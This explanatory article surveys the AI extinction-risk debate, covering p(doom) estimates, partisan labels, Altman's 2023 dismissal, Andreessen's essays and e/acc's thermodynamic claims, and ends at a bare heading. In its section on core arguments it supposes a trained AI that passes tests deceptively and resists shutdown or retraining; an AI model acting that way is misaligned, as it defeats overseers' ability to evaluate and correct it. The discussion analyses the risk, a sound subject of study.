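# Extinction-risk advocates and techno-optimists in the AI safety debate

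## The two positions and the names each gives the other

Extinction-risk advocates and techno-optimists are two loose groups in the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Extinction-risk advocates argue that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing all humans. Techno-optimists argue that technology, including AI, does so much good that it should keep advancing quickly. Both groups include people who build or fund AI, which is one reason outsiders find the debate hard to follow.

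The debate is roughly two decades old but reached the general public only in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. That May, some 350 scientists and executives signed a one-line statement that listed the "risk of extinction" from AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. None of these companies paused its own work, as The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* noted later that year.

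### The core arguments

The case for extinction risk starts from the AI companies' stated goal of building a system more capable than people. Engineers would train such a system by rewarding some outputs over others, which leaves it with whatever tendencies happened to score well. Nobody chose those tendencies, and nobody can yet reliably identify them by inspecting the system. A system with the wrong aims may still pass every test if behaving well gets it released. Once it can out-plan people, it has both a reason and the ability to stop them from switching it off or retraining it, since either would keep it from its aims. It need not hate people to harm them; they might simply be in the way. Engineers make most technology safe by fixing it after it fails, but the first serious failure here might leave nobody alive to fix it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods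 behind current AI, has put the burden of proof on the other side. He wrote that no one had given him a credible argument that people would be safe alongside powerful AIs that do not share their aims. He also estimated that the world was investing 50 to 100 times as much in making AI capable as in making it safe.

Techno-optimists argue from the history of technology. Vaccines, fertiliser and electricity made life longer and easier for billions of people, yet at each stage somebody predicted disaster, first that overpopulation would starve the world, then that the end of cheap oil would bring society down. A public that had acted on every such warning would have lost most of the gains. Techno-optimists also argue that if AI speeds up medical research, people will die in each year of delay who could have been saved by a faster programme. According to Prospect magazine, accelerationists think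 we owe it to future generations to hurry.

The family history of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, best illustrates the optimists' worry about delay, though many of them count him as an opponent. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% in the next three or four years. John Collison put the economic version of this worry to Amodei in an August 2025 podcast, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. If AI could bring growth of 10% a year, Collison asked, isn't the big risk that slightly wrong regulation slows it down? If growth would otherwise be about 3%, a one-year delay would leave output some 6% lower in every later year than it might have been.

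These arguments are compatible, and someone who accepts both has to ask how much a given delay would reduce the risk of extinction. A rough estimate can be made by counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, about 60 million of whom die each year. If AI would abolish death outright, which is a generous assumption for the optimist, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut that chance by about three quarters of a point. A person who thinks extinction quite likely could easily believe that a year of safety research would do this. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, puts the total chance below one in ten thousand, which is too low for any delay to reduce it by that much. A techno-optimist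 can also reply that a delay would not reduce the risk at all, because less careful rivals would keep developing AI during that year.

### Alignment and p(doom)

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley helped popularize the term in the mid-2010s. The radio reporter Kaste summarized the problem as how a company that builds something smarter than people can keep it on people's side. "Alignment" is also the name of a camp in another dispute, where the opposing camp is "Ethics", the researchers who study the harms AI already causes. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, call that split a false binary too.

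A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term seems to come from a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. It stayed an in-joke there until 2023. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer, stresses that the number doesn't imply inevitability, even though the word "doom" suggests it. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well, or at least not catastrophically.

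Published estimates of the risk cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught theorist who founded MIRI, gives more than 95%. Amodei gives 10% to 25%, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives zero. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was 14.4% and the median 5%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares the experts to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, a spread that would cast doubt on the cardiologists' judgment.

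Estimates of AI risk are hard to compare because they don't all refer to the same event. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about 20% for extinction. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving also says 50%, assuming somebody builds superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, has given two numbers, over 50% on his own reasoning and 10% to 20% once he allows for what other people think. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) therefore advises people to name the exact event they have in mind. That would clear up some of the spread, but Andreessen and Yudkowsky would still disagree, and wide disagreement among experts is not evidence that a risk is small.

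### Doomers, decels and accelerationists

"Doomer" is older than the AI debate. By 2008, members of internet forums about peak oil were using it for people who expected society to collapse when oil ran short. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a young man in a black beanie who has given up on life, and people soon applied it to climate pessimists too. By the time the word entered the AI debate, it meant both expecting the worst and having stopped trying. The second meaning fits poorly with people who spend their careers on safety research or lobbying for treaties. Using the word also implies part of the techno-optimist argument, because it groups the AI warning with earlier alarms that came to nothing.

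Techno-optimists use "doomer" as an insult, while journalists use it for convenience. (Andreessen has gone further and called the critics "a cult", according to Fortune (2024).) Many of the people it refers to dislike it. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei said in the interview that Lichtenberg reports, and he rejected the charge that he wants to slow things down. He then used the word himself for people who say that nobody can build AI safely, and called their arguments "nonsense". The word also conflates a forecast, that AI will probably kill everyone, with a policy, that nobody should build it yet. Rob Bensinger has proposed separate names for the policies, such as "AGI eventualist", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, the better-than-human AI that OpenAI set out to build. Nevin Freeman looked for a replacement for "doomer" itself and suggested "AI prepper",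 but neither his term nor Bensinger's has caught on.

"Decel", short for decelerationist, is slang in effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI to progress as fast as possible. It covers anyone who would slow AI for any reason, and hardly anybody applies it to themselves. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, an essay on the company's 2023 upheaval, uses "decels and doomers" in its subtitle without explanation, so its author evidently expected readers to know both terms.

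The names for techno-optimists have a less hostile history, mostly because techno-optimists chose them. Lichtenberg traces "accelerationism" to Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967) and "techno-optimism" to the years just after the Second World War. Andreessen adopted both terms in 2023. No insult for techno-optimists seems to be as widely used as those for extinction-risk advocates. "Boomer", for someone who believes in the AI boom, and "booster" come largely from the press.

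Each side also questions the other's motives. Accelerationists accuse the doomers of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Their critics answer that accelerationists profit from the technology they defend. Both accusations could be true of particular people, but neither bears on whether a system more capable than humans would be safe.

### Why one scale does not hold them

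Ranked from highest to lowest p(doom), the best-known figures are Yudkowsky, Amodei, LeCun and Andreessen, which is roughly how a newspaper would arrange them. Their order changes on almost any other question.

Amodei's view of how much good AI could do is close to Andreessen's. Amodei thinks that he and Anthropic have often described the benefits better than people who call themselves optimists, and he told an interviewer that he warns of the risks "because we can have such a good world if we get everything right". According to the essay *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, boosters and doomers both expect that something like AGI may arrive within a few years, and both think that the "realists" who deny this are doing harm.

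Someone can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. Amodei calls himself one of the most bullish people on AI's capabilities, and he also wants a national transparency standard for AI developers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for specific AI regulation in May 2023 while pushing his company to release more powerful models. The Economist judged that he sympathised with both groups.

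Attitudes to technology in general are an even worse guide to which side someone is on. Many extinction-risk advocates want more of nearly every technology except AI that surpasses people. Elon Musk, who makes electric cars and rockets, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models, and he has since built an AI company. Michel Justen observes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the man most responsible for warning the world about extinction, presumably Yudkowsky, also helped to launch Google DeepMind. Justen works at a journalism centre whose funder is itself a major player in the debate. The scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, who are hostile to both camps, place them in a single family of futurist ideologies.

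### The line-up in the press

In September 2026 the news agency AFP published a guide to the camps, which eNCA carried as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). Its doomers are Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark, who organised the pause letter. Its accelerationists are Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. AFP groups LeCun with them and says he has spent years dismissing the warnings. It places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle between the camps.

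AFP's grouping adequately shows who argues with whom, but it has problems as a guide to what they believe. The doomers' own risk estimates range from Amodei's 10% to Yudkowsky's 95% or more, and AFP presents Amodei as the industry's leading doomer a year after he said publicly that the word makes him angry. AFP puts people in the two camps and companies in the middle. It describes those companies by how they deal with Washington, so readers learn little about what anyone there expects AI to do.

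The guide also leaves out people who reject the terms of the argument, though other observers have recognised them for years. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (March 2023) described several groups with competing interests. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) gave weight to people alarmed by the current effects of chatbots and deepfakes. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard divides the debate into accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun discussed "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense. They protest and vote against data centres, and may want construction stopped even if they think extinction is far-fetched.

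### The dismissal of Sam Altman

AFP's guide also recalls that Altman survived "an in-house coup in 2023 led by safety-focused colleagues". That episode probably did more than any other to spread the two-camp story, though the story fits it badly. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. Reporters had little else to go on, and Crikey, an Australian news site, noted within days that analysis was defaulting to the fight between optimists and doomers. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) traced the conflict to Altman's haste to commercialise AI. The Economist saw the dismissal as the most dramatic sign yet of a split between "doomers" and "boomers", and a headline in Goudarzi's *A tale of two camps* (2023) gave the number of camps without naming them. By 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back.

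Later evidence suggests a different reason for Altman's removal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for a committee of OpenAI's new board. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review said that the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But people who had turned against Altman gave much the same account in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against the company came to trial. The former board member Helen Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Mira Murati, formerly the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell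 one person one thing and the next person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman responded that there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Safety had some part in the case against Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's chief scientist and deeply worried about advanced AI, had spent about a year gathering evidence against him, and his document for the board was 52 pages long. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted the creation of safe AGI among those goals. But his complaint was about lying, and a director who thought the extinction argument was nonsense could have made it too.

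## Marc Andreessen's 2023 essays against AI risk warnings

Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backs AI companies. In 2023 he published two essays on the firm's website that are probably still the best-known attack on AI risk warnings. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) came out on 6 June, a week after the one-line statement on extinction. He told the podcaster Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. In October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), a long list of beliefs about technology and markets with only a few lines on AI.

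### His case for AI and against the extinction argument

Andreessen begins the June essay with the benefits he expects from AI. He argues that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, and that people have used it to raise their standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. AI would add to that intelligence by giving every child an infinitely patient tutor and every scientist and doctor an assistant. He expects that even wars would kill fewer people, because commanders would make fewer mistakes. He calls developing AI "a moral obligation".

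He then takes up five fears about AI and accepts one of them, that it will help bad people do bad things. He proposes enforcing existing laws, which already forbid hacking and bioweapons, and using AI for defence. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, later made this defensive use central to his own reply to the manifesto. Andreessen rejects the fears about harmful speech, lost jobs and inequality. He argues that jobs will not run out because cheaper production creates new demand and so new work, and that AI will not worsen inequality because AI companies will make the most money by selling to all 8 billion people. He considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest danger.

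Andreessen writes far less about the argument that AI could cause human extinction than about the people who make it. He calls the idea that AI would decide to kill everyone a "category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is math and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive "than your toaster will". He also calls the warnings unscientific because, he says, the people who give them rarely name a result that would prove them wrong or a sign that the danger is getting close.

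With the toaster argument, Andreessen answers a claim that extinction-risk advocates don't usually make. They worry that training can leave a system with aims nobody chose, which could happen even if the system isn't alive. A chess program isn't alive, but it will take an undefended queen because doing so helps it win. Andreessen could reply that programmers gave the chess program its goal and can switch it off. The dispute would then be about whether engineers can control what training produces. That is the right dispute to have, but he doesn't take it up. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the June essay, also noticed that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate in the passage about tutors but as wanting nothing in the passage about extinction.

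Andreessen's demand for a test of the extinction argument is fairer. Researchers can't run an experiment on extinction itself, but they can test parts of the argument, such as whether trained systems acquire aims their developers didn't intend or resist correction. Andreessen's own claim that software will never have goals needs a test just as much, and he doesn't offer one.

### How he describes the people who warn

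Andreessen writes in June that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He then questions their motives, which he says he would "normally not do", because he finds their position so extreme.

Andreessen calls the sincere advocates "Baptists". They believe that only new laws can prevent disaster: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". He thinks they are naive. He criticizes people who build AI while warning about it by borrowing the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. An executive who warns that his product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful.

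This is the most plausible part of the portrait, since the companies whose staff signed the extinction statement kept building AI. But an executive who expects somebody to build advanced AI regardless, and wants that somebody to be careful, would do the same.

Andreessen says others who warn about AI risk are motivated by money. He includes chief executives who want regulation to keep out competitors, and the whole profession of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and risk researchers, who he says "are paid to be doomers".

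Finally, Andreessen says that AI risk has become a cult, and compares it to the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family. As evidence, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming transformation will change everything, and inserts AI terms in square brackets. The definition also fits his manifesto, in which he brings "the good news", expects an "intelligence takeoff" and ends with a list of patron saints. In either case, the resemblance to a religion doesn't show that the movement's factual claims are false.

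Andreessen adds that believers in AI risk are already calling for violence, including airstrikes on data centres. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. His proposal is frightening, but it concerns states enforcing an agreement, and Jacobs objects that Yudkowsky is hardly a typical critic of AI.

In the October essay, Andreessen says instead that the enemies are bad ideas and "not bad people". Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain, is now one item in a long list of these enemies. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has been waged against technology and life for six decades, under names that begin with "existential risk" and include "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "de-growth". He says that many of the ideas derive from Communism, and that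 the people captured by them suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's term for a bitterness that distorts a person's values. Techno-optimists, in his view, must help these people find their way out. The tone is milder than in June, but the essay makes even less allowance for people who became worried by looking at the evidence.

The de-growth label also fits the extinction-risk advocates badly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than almost anyone to establish the term "existential risk". In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) laments that suns are "illuminating and heating empty rooms" and wants humanity to colonise the local supercluster of galaxies.

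### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle proposed the model of Baptists and bootleggers in 1983 to explain how some regulations come about and last. His example was the bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for one day a week. The two groups didn't have to work together. Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, which bootleggers couldn't do, while bootleggers had money and a strong interest in keeping it. The form of the ban also suited bootleggers, since it stopped shops from selling alcohol but didn't remove the demand for it.

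Andreessen uses national Prohibition in the 1920s instead. He says the bootleggers of AI are chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by startups and open-source software. He adds his own claim that the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. As proof, he cites banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but the same banks are now much larger. He concludes that "even when the Baptists are right", they provide cover for the bootleggers.

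The banking example is weaker than he suggests. Several of the largest banks grew by buying failing rivals in 2008, two years before the act, and banks can grow for many reasons in a growing economy. Beyond their size, he would need to show that they grew because of the act or that they are no less likely to need a rescue.

The model is still useful for deciding where to look. If a large AI company supports a licensing rule, it's worth asking what the rule would cost that company and what it would cost a startup. A fixed cost of $10 million is trivial for a firm with billions in revenue and would close many small ones. A rule that applies only to developers who spend above some very high threshold puts the burden on the large firms. (Critics later accused Anthropic of playing the bootlegger in just this way.)

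The Baptists-and-bootleggers model can't be used to determine whether AI is dangerous, because a motive for making a claim does not make the claim false. Alcohol damaged people's livers regardless of who made money from banning it. Andreessen partly concedes this when he allows that the Baptists may be right. The model also can't settle whether to regulate, since that depends on whether the danger is worse than regulatory capture. A cartel would do far more harm than a few bad chatbots, but fairly little compared with extinction.

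Andreessen stretches the model further when he applies it to researchers, writing that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger". But people often take jobs in AI safety because they already fear AI. The same reasoning would make oncologists unreliable on the subject of cancer. Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links for people "paid to attack AI" and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of the technology along with some causes for concern.

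The model also applies to opponents of regulation. Their Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI will cure diseases, and their bootleggers are investors who would lose money if rules slowed AI down. Andreessen ends the June essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) put his net worth at around $1.8 billion and noted that early investors like him stand to gain most from what he promotes. His concern for startups is also what one would expect from a venture capitalist, whose business is owning parts of them.

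None of this shows that he's wrong about AI. He can also reasonably argue in his defence that people can get rich by doing good. In the manifesto he quotes Adam Smith on the butcher and the baker, who feed people out of self-interest, and cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. But a salaried safety researcher is entitled to the same defence.

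### Whether slowing AI is a form of murder

In the manifesto's most quoted passage, Andreessen writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". 404 Media presented this as a claim about regulation in *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, though his wording also covers a voluntary pause.

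The claim includes the deaths a delay would cause but omits any it might prevent. Even if AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year among the world's 8 billion people, a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused.

This slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because AI would save the people who die during the delay only if it didn't kill everyone first. Let P be the chance that AI launched today causes extinction, and r the amount by which a year of safety work lowers it. Launching today leaves 8 billion × (1 − P) people alive in expectation, and waiting leaves 7.94 billion × (1 − P + r). Waiting leaves more people alive if r is above about 0.75% × (1 − P). Someone who puts the risk at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, should want the year's delay if it would bring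 the risk below about 4.3%. Someone who puts it at 50% should want the delay if it would bring the risk below about 49.6%.

The answer changes enormously if future people count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates that the local supercluster contains 10 trillion stars and could support 10 billion people around each. Every second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this estimate looks like the strongest possible argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut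 the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

Andreessen can't easily dismiss those future people, since he wants them too. In the manifesto he calls the planet "dramatically underpopulated" and hopes for 50 billion people or more, and then many more on other planets. Given those values, even a tiny chance of extinction should worry him more than a few years of delay. He avoids this conclusion only by putting the chance at zero, so the charge of murder depends on the toaster argument.

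Someone who counts only people now alive has a better case for speed, as Bostrom accepted in 2003. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works through that case. It compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to surgery for severe heart disease, which the patient may not survive but will certainly die without. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

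His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, but would have about 1,400 with it if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If the new medicine adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. Neither limit applies to a short delay, because the model's only alternative to launching now is going without superintelligence forever. The model provides quite a strong argument against a permanent ban if one accepts its narrow view of whose lives count.

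Bostrom also models when to launch if safety work reduces the risk over time. If that work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching at once when the starting risk is 5%, after about eight months when it is 20%, and after more than nine years when it is 50%. The results are sensitive to how much distant years are valued. If safety work achieves nothing and the risk is 50%, the model favours launching immediately, but it favours never launching if future years of life are discounted by 3% a year.

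In a more elaborate version, developers often do best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because they learn most once they have the actual system to study. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Although the paper leans towards speed and ignores future generations, it often recommends slowing down somewhat.

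The model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. It gives everybody a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, to match a remaining life of 40 years, so 200 million people die in each year of delay. Bostrom's own figure for actual deaths is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. With the actual death rate, the eight-month wait becomes roughly eleven years, or somewhat less after allowing for the ageing of people now alive.

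| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that would justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75 percentage points |
| AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.075 |
| AI would prevent every death, but has a 50% chance of killing everyone | 0.38 |
| AI would give those it saves ten more years; extinction would cost each person 40 | 0.19 |
| AI would prevent every death, and 2.5% of people die each year, as in Bostrom's 2026 model | 2.5 |
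| Future generations count, as in Bostrom's 2003 paper | 0.0000001 |

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and says that the race towards superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. In Bostrom's model, older people have more to gain from speed than young people do, so by that measure Häggström is arguing against his own interest. Bostrom says that a full judgment would have to include important factors that he leaves out.

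The arithmetic partly supports Andreessen. Some people would die because of a delay, and anyone campaigning for a ban lasting many decades should explain why those deaths are acceptable. But whether a delay of a year or two would cause more deaths than it prevents depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which he never estimates. "Murder" is also a strange word for asking for a delay in order to prevent deaths. If it did apply, it would also apply to investors whose money sped up AI and so raised the chance of extinction. An increase of one percentage point would mean 80 million expected deaths.

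### Replies from other techno-optimists

Some techno-optimists welcomed the manifesto. James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist*, said in the introduction to Faster, Please's *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto to disagree with. The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed it with a couple of reservations, but wrote in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* that it didn't quite express what he meant by techno-optimism.

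The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, wrote "I am a techno-optimist, too," but rejected Andreessen's manifesto. In *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, he complains that Andreessen leaves out Chernobyl, thalidomide and nuclear war, and never acknowledges that flying is so safe because of airworthiness rules. Marcus thinks an optimist works to find and deal with risks so that the benefits can arrive, and doesn't treat the people who point them out as enemies. Andreessen also says that techno-optimism isn't a political philosophy and that he isn't a utopian. Meyer (2023) disputes both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

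Marcus isn't entirely fair. He says that Andreessen cites no empirical study, but the Nordhaus estimate is an empirical result, though Andreessen gives no reference for it. Marcus also lists global warming among the omissions. Andreessen doesn't use those words in the manifesto, but he does discuss carbon emissions and argues for nuclear power as the remedy. Marcus's point about aircraft is still a good one. Regulation helped air travel spread because people are more willing to board safer planes.

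The most useful reply was *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, published in Slow Boring by Matthew Yglesias, a pro-growth writer who doesn't call himself a techno-optimist in the piece. He agrees that technology has probably improved human life more than anything else has, and that activists in the 1970s did great damage by making nuclear power uneconomic. The fallacy is to infer from technology's overall benefits that every technology is good. Better methods of making fentanyl are technological progress, but he doubts that even Andreessen's allies in San Francisco welcome them. Nuclear power deserved lighter regulation, but nobody thinks shops should sell nuclear weapons. Technology's good average record is weak evidence about superhuman AI, which would be a very unusual case.

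Andreessen might answer that some technologies are harmful but that officials can't pick them out in advance, given how badly they misjudged nuclear power. Much of the manifesto supports this reading, especially its attacks on central planning and on the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence that it's safe. This is a serious argument, but it is about the competence of governments, and he would still need another way to deal with a technology that could kill everyone the first time it failed.

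### Andreessen since 2023

Andreessen and his firm, a16z, have mostly repeated this portrait of the critics. He still called them a cult in 2024. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* cites the June essay and applies the Baptists and bootleggers model to advocacy groups, describing idealists who "think they're protecting the public" and opportunists who know they are protecting market share. On 1 January 2026 the firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, an October 2023 podcast episode in which the two business partners discuss the manifesto.

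Andreessen's forecasts have become a little more cautious about speed. According to the summary of a16z's spring interview *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks AI utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", because a world of 8 billion people is messy and slow to adopt things. That June, he argued in Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and a lack of infrastructure. Slow adoption is a better objection to the extinction argument than his toaster comparison, because events could prove it wrong. But it may not be enough, because the danger that extinction-risk advocates describe could begin inside a single company, long before most people had adopted AI.

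## Effective accelerationism and its critics

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is an online movement for faster AI development. It began a year before Andreessen's essays, and he and Garry Tan both added "e/acc" to their social media profiles in 2023. Andreessen argues mainly from what technology has done for people, while the movement's founders start from thermodynamics. At least one founder accepts a future in which machines outlast people.

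### Origins

In May 2022 a Twitter account under the name Beff Jezos posted "Introducing effective accelerationism". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the account's description of effective accelerationism (e/acc) as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several people asked in early replies what e/acc was. Four pseudonymous authors, including Jezos and one who went by bayeslord, explained the idea in a newsletter that month. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists give priority to AI risk.

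In December 2023, Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then co-founded Extropic, a startup that designs chips for AI. Its reporters matched details from the account to Verdon's career, and a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver supported the identification with a voice comparison.

Verdon explained his pseudonym in mid-2026, when the physicist Steve Hsu and the documentary maker John Greer interviewed him for Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He said he had felt watched at Google and chose a pun on the name of Amazon's founder so that people would look at the wrong company. He explained the account's tone by saying that social media pushes every debate to two extremes, so he took the position furthest from the prevailing one, whatever his own view was. He also found that a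 hundred short posts a day reached far more people than one careful post. He called Jezos an "instrumental character", so the posts are a poor guide to what he believes, and it's fairer to judge the movement by its longer texts and his interviews.

### The thermodynamic argument

The fullest early statement is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord published in July 2022. They begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate more of it. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy. In their account, living things do this and replicate because more copies do it faster, and intelligence helps them find resources. They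 describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that also compete for resources, and conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.

Effective accelerationists base their policy on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that a civilisation adapts best when it has plenty of variety and competition. They argue that regulators suppress variety and rely on crude models of a system too complex to predict. They therefore believe they should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

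The complaint about regulators is a familiar one that economists have made for decades without any help from physics. The physics itself doesn't support the claim about the universe. England's theory builds on the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which relates the probability of a process to the probability of its exact reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(S/k)

Here S is the entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is almost impossible to undo, which is why eggs don't unscramble. But anyone who wants to know which of two different processes, A and B, is more likely has to apply the formula to both:

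P(A) / P(B) = e^((S_A − S_B)/k) × P(reverse of A) / P(reverse of B)

The last factor can be small enough to offset the first. A lump of coal would produce plenty of entropy if it burned, yet it can lie in a shed for a century because nothing lights it. The amount of entropy a future would produce is therefore not enough to show how likely that future is.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics behind effective accelerationism, describes the movement's core idea as a simple principle that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. Even if high-entropy futures were always likelier, it wouldn't follow that such life is favoured. A large forest fire isn't intelligent, but it turns free energy into entropy faster than a small town does.

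Fisher's theorem is also a poor fit. Selection improves a population because less fit members leave fewer descendants while the others carry on. More variance helps under those conditions, but not when one bad outcome could kill the whole population, which is what extinction-risk advocates worry about. Hsu suggested that these advocates would accept as much variance as possible once the worst outcomes were ruled out. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because unpredictable breakthroughs come from the same wide spread of outcomes. He is right that some caution prevents breakthroughs, but he didn't show that every precaution does.

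### From what physics favours to what people should do

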